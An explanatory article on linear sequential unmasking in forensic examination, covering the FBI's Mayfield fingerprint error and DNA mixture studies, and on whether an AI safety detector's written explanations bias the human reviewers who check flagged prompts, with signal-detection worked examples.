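# Linear sequential unmasking in forensic examination, and whether a detector's explanation anchors the people who review flagged prompts

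## The shared problem: judging evidence after being told what it shows

Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) is a procedure for forensic laboratories in which examiners analyse and document the evidence from a crime before they see the material they will compare it with. It is meant to stop examiners' expectations from shaping their findings. Companies that run AI systems face a similar problem when they ask people to check the output of automated safety filters. In both settings, people often learn what another person or a filter concluded before they judge the evidence themselves.

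In a hypothetical burglary case, a fingerprint examiner has to decide whether the same finger made two prints. One is a smudged mark that police lifted from a window frame. This is the trace evidence, the item of unknown origin. The other is the reference material, the item of known origin, which here is a clean print they took from a suspect. The paperwork mentions that the suspect has confessed. Examiners routinely receive background information like this. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, reports that fingerprint examiners learn of a suspect's criminal history over 40% of the time.

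At an AI company, a detector is an automated classifier or language model that marks prompts or chats as possible violations of the company's rules. It might flag a prompt and add a paragraph above it stating that the user is asking about medicine doses in a way that suggests a plan to poison a relative. A reviewer reads the paragraph, then the prompt, and upholds or dismisses the flag. The flag is a false flag if the prompt breaks no rule, which may be the case if the user is a carer worried about an accident.

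Detectors that explain their verdicts in writing are fairly new. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and returns a label or a score. Newer detectors take a written policy and a piece of text, and return a conclusion and the reasoning for it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one that anyone can download. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives a sample output with a verdict, the rules at issue, a confidence level of "high" and a one-sentence rationale: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing." The guide advises developers to have the model decide and then justify briefly, so the reader gets the case for one verdict and no case against it. It also suggests that such output can reduce moderators' mental load and increase trust in automated decisions. Whether the detector deserves that added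 trust depends on how often it is right.

### Contextual bias, automation bias and anchoring

Contextual bias is a change in judgement caused by information irrelevant to the task. The standard example in fingerprint comparison is a suspect's confession, which may be good evidence of guilt but does not change the ridges on either print. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, note that irrelevant information has had more influence where the evidence was hard to read, such as distorted bitemarks and inconclusive polygraph charts. Borderline prompts would be the natural counterpart in a review queue.

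Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people who rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It distinguishes between overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it and acting on the system's incorrect advice. A reviewer who sees only flagged prompts can make only the second error, because they never see the violations the detector missed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the European Union's AI Act names. Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of it.

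Anchoring occurs when a value or verdict people see first pulls their final judgement towards it. The idea goes back to 1974, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that even an irrelevant starting value had this effect.

Contextual bias is defined by whether the information is relevant, automation bias by whether a machine produced it, and anchoring by when the person received it. Reading a detector's explanation before the prompt can trigger more than one of these biases at once, and some researchers do not separate them sharply. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treat anchoring on machine advice as a facet of automation bias. The distinction still matters when designing a review process because the remedies differ. A laboratory can reduce contextual bias by permanently withholding irrelevant information, such as a confession,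 from the examiner. A reviewer who overrates the detector needs a more accurate understanding of its error rate, and will keep deferring to it even if the explanation comes later. Changing the order should help by itself only if the problem is anchoring.

### A change of mind is not in itself a bias

An explanation may contain something the reviewer did not know. Suppose a reviewer mistakes a slang word in a prompt for a brand of sweets, and the detector's explanation correctly identifies it as a street name for fentanyl. A reviewer who then upholds the flag is simply better informed.

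Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, sets out a formal test for sorting such cases, which he takes from the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Let E stand for what the examiner observes in the two patterns, and CI for some piece of contextual information. CI is irrelevant to the task if both of these equations hold:

p(E | same source) = p(E | same source, CI)

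p(E | different source) = p(E | different source, CI)

If either condition fails, CI is relevant. For example, it is relevant that a print came from a curved surface, because curvature changes how a given finger's print looks. A confession has no such effect. If the suspect left the mark, the prints should look alike whether or not he confessed, and if somebody else left it, the confession does not make them more similar.

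In the spirit of this test, the meaning of the slang word is relevant to the reviewer's task because it affects how to read the text. The detector's bare verdict and its "high" confidence are harder to classify. They add no facts about the prompt, but the verdict of a detector that is right four times in five is evidence of the likely answer, so a reviewer who wants to be right has a reason to rely on it.

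Thompson calls the same temptation in forensic work the criminalist's paradox. An examiner who lets a confession decide a close call may be right more often, but the court becomes more likely to reach the wrong outcome. This is because jurors hear about both the confession and the fingerprint match, treat them as independent evidence, and so count the confession twice. A company runs the same risk if it treats a reviewer's decision as an independent check on the detector when the reviewer has partly adopted the detector's view.

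Relevant information can also bias judgment. Dror lists reference material as a source of bias in its own right, although examiners can't make a comparison without it. An examiner who studies the suspect's print first may then look for its features in the smudged one. Similarly, a useful explanation from the detector could draw a reviewer's attention to the alarming phrase and away from the sentence that makes it innocent.

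### How to measure the pull

Where the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves it. The usual index is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees a machine estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of zero means the advice had no effect, and a weight of one means the pathologist adopted it fully. A weight above zero does not prove an error. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although moving halfway would generally be sensible if the advice is well meant and independent.

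In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimates on view. Accuracy improved overall, but the AI's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and experts gave up a correct initial judgement for incorrect AI advice at a rate of about 7%.

A decision to uphold or dismiss a flag has no such scale. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes an alternative, the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their initial answer for the machine's. Both measures need an initial answer, and a reviewer who reads the explanation before the prompt never forms one. The remaining option is to compare decisions made with and without explanations.

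Reliance is the quantity to compare. It is the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the machine's advice, counted separately for correct and incorrect advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. They argue that agreement alone is a poor measure because a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well without judging anything. Their review narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of those studies tested novices, which seriously limits what we can conclude from this research about trained reviewers.

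An invented example shows why the separate counts matter. A detector flags 100 prompts, of which 80 are violations and 20 are false flags. One reviewer sees each prompt with only its flag. A second, equally able reviewer also sees a written explanation of each flag.

| Invented example | Flag only | Flag and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations upheld (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| False flags upheld (of 20) | 6 | 10 |
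| Agreement with the detector (of 100) | 82 | 88 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 90 | 88 |

Agreement rises by six while correct decisions fall by two. Reliance on correct flags rises from 95% to 97.5%, and reliance on incorrect flags rises from 30% to 50%. A manager who tracked only agreement would think the explanations had helped.

Overall accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of cases. If the reviewers' percentages stay the same but 95 of the 100 prompts are violations, correct decisions now rise from about 94 to about 95, even though reviewers still uphold half of all false flags.

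In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from a language model that was right on 75% of the listings. Half the participants also read explanations, which raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The experiment gave no sign that explanations made people better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy rose by about three points, but agreeing more often raises accuracy when three-quarters of the advice is right.

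### Separating discernment from willingness to say yes

Signal detection theory offers a way to pull these effects apart. It assumes that each prompt leaves the reviewer with an impression of how dangerous it is. Violations look more dangerous on average than false flags, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer upholds every flag whose prompt looks dangerous enough to pass some threshold. Let H be the share of violations upheld and F the share of false flags upheld. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

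d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.645. The measure d' (read "d-prime") is sensitivity, the distance between the average violation and the average false flag in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The criterion c is the position of the reviewer's threshold. It is zero when the reviewer favors neither answer and negative when the reviewer leans towards upholding the flag.

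With the flag only, H is 0.95 and F is 0.30:

d' = 1.645 − (−0.524) ≈ 2.17

c = −(1.645 − 0.524) / 2 ≈ −0.56

With the explanation, H is 0.975 and F is 0.50:

d' = 1.960 − 0 = 1.96

c = −(1.960 + 0) / 2 = −0.98

The fall in c means that the reviewer with explanations upheld flags on weaker evidence. The reviewer without them already leaned toward upholding flags, which is reasonable when four flags in five are right. The fall in d' means that the reviewer with explanations was slightly worse at telling right flags from false ones, but this result depends on very few decisions. If that reviewer had upheld eight false flags instead of ten, both reviewers would have made 90 correct decisions and d' would have risen to 2.21, while c would still have fallen, to −0.85.

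An informative explanation should raise d', while anchoring on the word "violation" would lower c. But a lower c does not prove anchoring, because a reviewer who has learned that the detector is usually right might deliberately lower the threshold. To distinguish anchoring from a deliberate change, an experimenter has to vary when the reviewer sees the explanation.

Lowering the threshold makes a reviewer's positive decisions weaker evidence, even when the reviewer's accuracy holds up. Thompson fitted a signal-detection model to data from a large study of fingerprint examiners. At the threshold those examiners used, a reported match was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different ones. Lowering the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation halved that ratio, to around 250. In the invented queue, an upheld flag is about 3.2 times as likely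 for a violation as for a false flag when the reviewer sees no explanation (0.95 divided by 0.30), and 1.95 times as likely when the reviewer sees one. Anyone who suspends accounts based on upheld flags can't tell from the decisions alone that the evidence has become weaker.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports such a shift. In the experiment, 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The criterion was 0.19 lower for people who received a recommendation than for people who had no help, and 0.34 lower for those who also received explanations and cues about uncertainty. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably. Each group was compared only with the unaided one, so the gap between 0.19 and 0.34 merely suggests that the explanations had an added effect. Participants who knew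 more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect the criterion.

The formulas assume that impressions of violations and of false flags follow normal curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no decisions cannot show whether this is true. The formulas also fail when a rate is 0 or 1. If a reviewer dismisses all 20 false flags, F is zero and z(F) is minus infinity; the common fix is to replace the zero with 0.5/20, or 0.025.

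The larger practical obstacle is that nobody can calculate H and F without knowing which prompts are violations. Laux and Ruschemeier raise this difficulty about the AI Act, arguing that automation bias is hard to prove because nobody can establish the true, unbiased outcome for many oversight decisions. Mishra and colleagues had three car experts decide the right answers without seeing the AI's advice. A company could do the same with a sample of flagged prompts, provided the people who decide the answers have not read the detector's explanations.

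## The Mayfield fingerprint error and the experiments on what examiners know

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from a terrorist attack to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. The case became a standard example of reference material distorting an examiner's reading of the trace evidence, partly because the first examiner left a record of what he saw before he looked at Mayfield's print. The fullest account is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

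### From a plastic bag in Madrid to an arrest in Oregon

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people and injured more than 1,400. In a stolen van near one of the stations, Spanish police found a blue plastic bag of detonators with two usable fingerprints on it. They sent images of these and 12 other prints abroad through Interpol.

Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI Laboratory's fingerprint unit, marked seven features on one of the prints from the bag and searched the FBI's databases, which covered more than 47 million people. Each search returned up to 20 candidates. Mayfield's left index fingerprint, on file since his arrest as a teenager in 1985 on a charge that was later dropped, was fourth on one list. Green saw an identification number but no name, and he decided that the prints matched.

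His unit chief, Michael Wieners, looked at the two prints side by side and said the comparison looked good. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, then verified the match, knowing that a colleague had already made it. Two other examiners looked informally and noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other worried about the upper left part of the mark, which did not fit Mayfield's finger, but he may have mentioned this to Green only in passing.

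The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI Laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness. On 19 May an independent court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI, and on the same day the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day after two weeks there, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

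### Reasoning backwards from the suspect's print

The error was partly bad luck. Fingerprint examiners work mainly with the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and as many as ten of these points were arranged in roughly the same way on Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. The Office of the Inspector General found no record of two people's prints resembling each other this closely. It also warned that a search through millions of prints is designed to find near misses like this one.

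But Green charted 15 points of agreement, and the resemblance accounts for only ten of them. To explain the rest, the investigators compared the seven points he had marked for the database search, the chart he made after seeing Mayfield's print, and the prints of Daoud, the true source.

Green had originally marked four ridge endings and three splits. With Mayfield's clear print beside the smudged mark, he changed all three splits to endings and one of the endings to a split, and he moved another ending down by one ridge. All five changes brought his reading of the mark closer to Mayfield's print. A comparison with Daoud's print later showed that Green's first reading had been right in four of the five cases.

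He also found new features. Five of the 15 points on his chart correspond to nothing on Daoud's finger. All five were blurred or ambiguous in the mark, and none was among the seven he had marked at the start. Green and Wieners then counted much finer details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, which Green had not looked for until he began the comparison. None of these appear on Daoud's finger either. Wieners found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", though they were visible in only one of Mayfield's prints and missing from another taken the same day.

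The investigators attributed part of the error to this circular reasoning. A real resemblance made Mayfield a serious candidate. The examiners then read the unclear parts of the mark in light of his print and counted the new readings as further evidence that the mark was his. By then they were confident enough to explain away the upper left part of the mark as a separate touch, perhaps by another finger or another person. Green told the investigators that he routinely disregarded his original markings once he began comparing, so he never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong.

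Contextual information seems to have had little to do with the original mistake. Mayfield is a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but the examiners knew neither fact when they matched the prints. They had learned both by the time the Spanish police objected to the match. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that what the FBI had learned about Mayfield contributed to its failure to reconsider the match.

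The role of the second opinions is harder to settle. The FBI convened a panel of outside experts in June 2004, and several members thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the later examinations. The investigators did not find the evidence for this compelling, partly because the court's expert made the same mistake without any loyalty to FBI colleagues. But that expert, Kenneth Moses, knew the FBI's conclusion before he examined the prints, which weakens their argument. He later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

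### The FBI's linear approach

The Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners record the features they see in a mark, and the type of each feature where they can tell, before the comparison begins. They should give less weight to features they notice only afterwards. Since most database searches don't produce a match, the Office suggested a shortcut in which an examiner could glance at the candidates first and, if one looked promising, put that print aside and document the mark before going further.

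The FBI adopted a stricter order, which it calls the linear approach. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), examiners had to complete and document their analysis of a mark before viewing any known print, including in database searches. If they later relied on a feature that was not in the original record, they had to mark it on a second photograph and leave the first unchanged. SWGFAST's *Standard for the Documentation of Analysis, Comparison, Evaluation, and Verification (ACE-V)* (2012), from a working group that sets standards for American fingerprint examiners, also requires examiners to document the mark before comparing it.

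The approach let examiners change their reading. The FBI's rules did not require them to give late discoveries less weight, though the FBI advised caution in its training materials. The later LSU rules set limits on revision. In a standard verification, the second examiner still knew the first one's conclusion. The FBI reserved blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know that conclusion, for the cases with the greatest risk of error, such as those that rest on a single print.

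*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) measured how much examiners revise their annotations when they work in this order. Each of 170 practising examiners received 22 pairs of prints. The software showed only the mark at first, and revealed the known print after the examiner had annotated the mark and judged it usable. Every examiner made some changes, and they added or deleted features in 90.3% of the cases where they went on to declare a match.

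In the one false identification, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the known print, which looks very much like the Mayfield error. But examiners also made changes in the great majority of correct identifications, so a revision alone is weak evidence that the conclusion is wrong. Ulery and colleagues point out that an examiner who sees a possible alignment spends more time on the mark and so may notice more. A very large number of late additions might be a better warning sign, although one false identification is too few to establish this. The main benefit of the linear approach is that somebody else can see the changes and ask about them.

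Some practitioners prefer to move back and forth between the two prints because looking from the known print back to the mark is necessary for finding discrepancies, which can rule a suspect out. The practice becomes dangerous when examiners use the known print to look for more agreement. Ulery and colleagues cite an older study of British examiners who had to find 16 matching points before declaring a match. Once these examiners had reached an "inner conviction", they used the known print to "tease the points out" of the mark.

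### Sources of bias in the case itself

Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who has run many of the experiments in this field, lists eight sources of bias. Three of them come from the case and the other five from the person doing the work or from human nature. He numbers the three as levels:

| Level | Source | How it can bias the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evidence itself | A horrific crime or a sympathetic victim stirs emotions and a wish to solve the case |
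| 2 | The reference material | The examiner searches the evidence for the suspect's features |
| 3 | Contextual information | A confession or a criminal record creates an expectation about the answer |

The original Mayfield error belongs mainly to level 2, and the failure to reconsider it belongs partly to level 3. The distinction affects the remedy, because a laboratory can withhold a criminal record permanently but can only delay showing the suspect's print. Dror applies the same reasoning outside the laboratory. He argues that police who show a witness a video should ask whether the witness recognises anyone, rather than whether a particular suspect appears in it, and that jurors should hear a recording before they read the transcript.

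In a review queue, the detector's explanation belongs to both level 2 and level 3, because it points to particular features, as a suspect's print does, and gives the answer, as a confession does.

Exposure to irrelevant information is common. Dror's figure of over 40% covers only the suspect's criminal history, and the FBI's verifiers also routinely knew the earlier conclusion. To find out how many examiners change their judgement as a result, researchers have to vary the information while keeping the evidence the same.

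### Examiners who contradicted themselves

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the Mayfield case to mislead fingerprint experts. They gave each of five experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in real casework, and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. None of the experts recognised their pair. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported that one expert still called the prints a match, three said they did not match and one could not decide.

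David Charlton, one of the researchers, ran a British police fingerprint laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, he had been certain that examiners would stand by their decisions and had urged Dror not to waste his time.

Five experts are too few to establish how common the effect is, because four out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The hint was also extremely strong, since it amounted to telling the experts that the FBI had already admitted the match was wrong. No comparison group judged its old cases again without a hint, so we can't know how many experts would have changed their minds anyway.

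*Why Experts Make Errors* (Dror and Charlton, 2006) addressed some of these problems in a second experiment. Six experts each judged eight pairs from their own past cases, for a total of 48 decisions. For four of the pairs, the researchers supplied more ordinary information that pointed away from the expert's earlier conclusion. The experts changed six of the 48 decisions. Four experts changed at least one, and one of them changed three, according to The Scotsman.

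In this experiment, the experts changed four of the 24 decisions they made with misleading information, or 17%, and two of the 24 they made without it, or about 8%. People often quote the 17% as the share of judgements that changed, but it covers only the decisions made with misleading information. If the information had no effect and the six changes fell at random among the 48 decisions, at least four would fall among those 24 about a third of the time. Researchers would need roughly 250 decisions in each condition to reliably detect a rise from 8% to 17%.

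Some inconsistency is normal. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same fingerprint evidence twice changed their conclusion about 10% of the time. An examiner who contradicts an earlier decision may therefore have been unsure all along. The second experiment is good evidence that experts are inconsistent but only weak evidence that context makes them more so.

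### A DNA mixture without the case file

In 2011 Dror and the geneticist Greg Hampikian tried a similar test with a mixture of several people's DNA from a real gang rape case. Such mixtures can be hard to interpret because the analyst has to decide which signals belong together and which are noise. The analysts on the case knew that one of the accused men had agreed to testify against the others in return for a lighter sentence. They concluded that one of the men he named could not be excluded as a contributor to the mixture.

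Dror and Hampikian gave the same data and the suspect's profile to 17 DNA analysts at another laboratory, without telling them the background of the case. Only one agreed that the suspect could not be excluded, while four called the evidence inconclusive and 12 excluded him.

Context is a plausible explanation for the large contrast, but this was a single case. The original analysts also worked in a different laboratory, which may have read mixtures differently. Nobody gave the background story to a second group at the same laboratory as the 17, which would have isolated its effect. The 17 also disagreed among themselves without hearing the story, so the sample clearly left a lot of room for judgement. Since all of them had the suspect's profile, the study tested contextual information but did not test the kind of backward reasoning that misled Green.

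### Are hard comparisons more vulnerable?

The two best-known examples fit the pattern that Stewart and Kukucka noted, in which irrelevant information matters more when the evidence is hard to read. Another FBI unit chief rated the quality of the Madrid mark 2 or 3 out of 10, and the DNA sample was a difficult mixture. Neither case can show that clear evidence would have protected the examiners, because that requires an experiment with both clear and hard-to-read evidence.

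Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, ran an experiment with 195 people recruited online. Participants watched 36 short videos of a man walking down a corridor, made to look like security camera footage. Half the participants saw the videos in high resolution and half in low. After each video, they read that a "super-recognizer", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had decided that the man matched a photograph, had decided that he did not, or had not seen the video. Then they saw the photograph and decided for themselves whether it matched. The super-recognizer's reported decisions were wrong as often as they were right, so they carried no information about the answer.

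Participants tended to be more accurate after reading a correct statement about an earlier verdict and less accurate after reading a wrong one. When the photograph did show the man in the video, participants who read nothing about an earlier verdict were right 82% of the time. A false statement that the faces did not match lowered this to about 76%. When the photograph showed someone else, a false statement that the faces matched lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

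The measures of sensitivity (d') and threshold (c) from signal detection theory make the pattern clearer. They are approximate here because they come from the averages for each condition:

| Earlier verdict | Said "match", same man | Said "match", different man | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 83.5% | 24.5% | 1.66 | −0.14 |
| None | 82.3% | 21.3% | 1.72 | −0.07 |
| No match | 75.5% | 16.6% | 1.66 | +0.14 |

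Participants could tell the faces apart about equally well in all three conditions. What changed was how readily they said "match".

The evidence on difficulty is less clear. With high-resolution videos, accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher after a correct statement than after a wrong one. With low-resolution videos, the gap was between 9 and 10 points. A larger gap with low-resolution videos is what one would expect, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. Curley and colleagues themselves cite a systematic review in support of this pattern. The same review found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which confirmation bias influenced judgements, so the evidence for bias in general does not depend only on the small fingerprint experiments.

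Practitioners often reply that training and experience protect them. Dror calls this a fallacy, because experience also strengthens expectations about what the evidence will show. In the face experiment, participants who scored better on a standard test of face recognition were influenced as well. But this doesn't settle the question, because the scores did not predict how accurately people judged the videos, and only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recognizer.

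The task also differed from document or fingerprint work in that participants read the earlier verdict after the video had ended, so they had to rely on their memory of the face. An examiner can return to the mark and a reviewer can reread the prompt, which gives them a chance to correct a false impression. Green had that chance too, but he used it to find more points of agreement.

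## The DNA proposal of 2008 and the LSU rules of 2015

Two years after the government's report on the Mayfield error, a group of scientists and lawyers proposed a similar order of work for DNA testing, which they called sequential unmasking. Dan Krane, a biologist at Wright State University in Ohio, and ten others had met in Washington in December 2007, and they set out the proposal in a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*. Forensic Bioinformatics, an Ohio company where one of them worked, reprints the letter on its web page *Sequential Unmasking*, with the criticisms it drew and the replies. In 2015 four of the original group and three others, including Dror, added limits on revision and named the result linear sequential unmasking.

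### Why a DNA mixture leaves room for judgement

A forensic DNA test examines a dozen or so places on the genome, called loci, where a short piece of genetic code repeats. People differ in how many repeats they have at each locus, and each variant is an allele, which laboratories name by its number of repeats. Someone with the genotype 15,17 at a locus inherited 15 repeats from one parent and 17 from the other. The test produces a chart on which each allele appears as a peak, and more DNA generally gives a taller peak.

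A good sample from one person has one or two peaks at each locus. A mixture usually has more, and the chart doesn't show which peaks belong together. In an example from Thompson's *Forensic DNA Evidence* (2012), a mixture has alleles 15, 16 and 17 at one locus, so a contributor could have any of six genotypes there: 15,15; 15,16; 15,17; 16,16; 16,17 or 17,17. This ambiguity builds up across the profile. One complete single-person profile in his example would fit about one in 250 billion unrelated white Americans, while a mixture that contains it would fit about one in 790,000.

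Small or degraded samples are harder still to interpret. A contributor's allele may fail to appear, which analysts call drop-out, and false peaks may appear. Forensic Bioinformatics warns that a strong signal in one dye colour can create a false peak in another, and that analysts may miss the mistake when they expected or wanted to find that peak. Laboratories therefore set thresholds for peak height, and each has to work out its own values. In a 2012 training example from NIST, the US standards institute, analysts disregard peaks below 50 units. They accept peaks between 50 and 200 units, but can't be confident that the same person's other allele would have appeared too.

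Thresholds still leave much to the analyst's judgment. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011), the study in which 17 analysts disagreed about the rape sample, cites NIST research in which many laboratories interpreted the same mixture data. The laboratories' statistics for including the same person ranged from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in 1.18 quadrillion.

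### The order of work in the 2008 letter

Under the 2008 letter, the analyst first examines only the crime-scene sample. The analyst decides which alleles are present, how many people contributed and how likely the test is to have missed something, then writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person.

Next the analyst sees the profiles of people whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault. The analyst uses these to work out the unknown contributor's possible profiles and updates the list. The laboratory also calculates what share of the population would have a profile on the list. Nobody compares the suspects' profiles with the list until that figure is recorded.

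The letter also proposed a case manager, a qualified colleague who would know the facts of the case, decide what to test and keep irrelevant information from the analyst. Analysts often know a great deal about the investigation. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) quotes laboratory notes in which a California analyst described the suspect as a gang member who "never serves time" and wrote that the prosecutor wanted to connect him to the scene.

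Krane's group pointed to cold hits to show that the order was practical. In these cases, a laboratory has no suspect and searches a database with the crime-scene profile, so analysts already have to interpret the sample without a suspect's profile to compare it with.

### One mixture at one locus

The example below is invented, but the locus and the three suspects come from Krane, in *Interpretation errors in DNA profiling*, a set of lecture slides. A swab contains DNA from a victim, whose genotype at the locus is 15,16, and from one unknown man. The chart has four peaks:

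| Allele | Height | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,100 | Victim |
| 16 | 1,050 | Victim |
| 17 | 210 | Unknown man |
| 12 | 60 | Unknown man, or noise |

By the thresholds in the NIST example, the 12 only just counts as a peak, and the 17 is only just tall enough to suggest that no partner allele has gone missing. Both are close calls, and an analyst who already knows the suspect's genotype can resolve them in his direction:

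| Suspect | Genotype | Reading that keeps him in |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | 17,17 | The 12 is noise |
| Dick | 12,17 | The 12 is real, and chance made it shorter than the 17 |
| Harry | 14,17 | The 12 is noise, and his 14 dropped out |

These things all happen in small samples, so each explanation looks reasonable on its own. In Krane's slides, too, the analyst takes the suspects one at a time and finds a reason not to exclude each one.

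Now suppose the analyst has to record a reading first, and writes that the 12 is noise and that no allele is missing. The man's second allele must then be another 17, or a 15 or 16 hidden under the victim's peaks. The possible genotypes are 15,17; 16,17; and 17,17. When the laboratory reveals Dick's profile, this list excludes him. To include Dick, the analyst would have to change the recorded reading of the 12, and anyone who read the file could see that the change was made after Dick's profile was revealed. If the analyst had recorded the 12 as real, the list would have excluded Tom and Harry.

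The record also protects the statistics. If p and q are the frequencies of two alleles, the standard formulas give p² for the share of people who have two copies of the first and 2pq for the share who have one of each. Suppose that allele 12 has a frequency of 1%, alleles 15 and 16 have 25% each, and allele 17 has 20%. The share of men who fit depends on the reading:

12 is noise, nothing missing: 2(0.25)(0.20) + 2(0.25)(0.20) + 0.20² = 0.24

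12 is real: 2(0.01)(0.20) = 0.004

12 is noise, a partner may be missing: 1 − 0.80² = 0.36

The last line covers every man with at least one 17. An analyst who counts the 12 as real because Dick is the suspect will report that only one man in 250 fits. But if the analyst would also have found a reason to include Tom, Harry or anyone else with a 17, the true figure is 36%. The report would then make the evidence against Dick look 90 times as strong as it is.

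The Houston police laboratory overstated the evidence far more in the case of Josiah Sutton, a young Texan convicted of rape. According to Thompson, the laboratory reported a figure of 1 in 690,000, which was the frequency of Sutton's own profile, although about one person in 15 would have fitted the mixture. Later DNA testing excluded him. The analyst knew that the victim had identified Sutton, which may have affected how she read the samples. That knowledge doesn't explain the statistic, because the laboratory routinely made the same error in mixture cases. Calculating the figure before seeing Sutton's profile would have prevented the error whatever its cause.

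In his 2011 article, Thompson acknowledged a gap in the procedure. Some calculations depend on how probable drop-out would be if this particular suspect had contributed, and the analyst can determine that only after seeing the suspect's profile. Thompson also thought that sequential unmasking might suit only tests like DNA, where an analyst can list the characteristics of possible contributors in advance. A fingerprint examiner can describe a smudged mark but can't list every finger that might have left it.

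### The dispute over whether DNA work needed the change

The first critics accepted the reasoning but questioned the evidence. The biologist Jeffrey Wells, in an exchange reprinted by Forensic Bioinformatics, agreed that a suspect's profile should not influence how analysts read a sample. But he wrote that nobody knew how often it did, so nobody would be able to tell whether the new procedure had helped.

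Krane's group replied that the effect was well established in psychology and in other forensic fields. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, then checked the eight studies the group relied on. Several had tested only students, and one had tested 180 mental health experts and found no significant bias. In Dror and Charlton's experiment with fingerprint experts, five of the six changed decisions had moved away from a match, so there was weaker evidence that context produces false matches than that it produces false exclusions. Ostrum warned that adopting a remedy before anyone understood the problem might do more harm than good.

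The group answered with details of a 1984 experiment on forged cheques. Its 12 participants were part-time students, but four of them were already court-qualified document examiners. Six participants received potentially biasing information and handwriting from one suspect, and four of them wrongly concluded that he had signed the cheques. The other six received no such information and handwriting from three suspects, and all of them correctly cleared all three. The contrast is striking for such a small experiment, but the groups differed in the number of suspects as well as in background information, and having three suspects to choose from may by itself have made participants more careful.

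Ostrum was right that the research could not say how common the bias was. None of the eight studies tested whether sequential unmasking reduces errors, either. The group's better argument was that the procedure cost virtually nothing, in which case even a modest chance of preventing a wrongful conviction would justify it.

### The 2015 rules

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, applied the idea to forensic comparisons in general. Their version of LSU has five steps:

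1. The examiner analyses the trace evidence without seeing the reference material.
2. The examiner documents that analysis.
3. The examiner states how confident he or she is in it.
4. The examiner sees the reference material and makes the comparison.
5. The examiner may revise the original analysis only within set limits, and documents any change.

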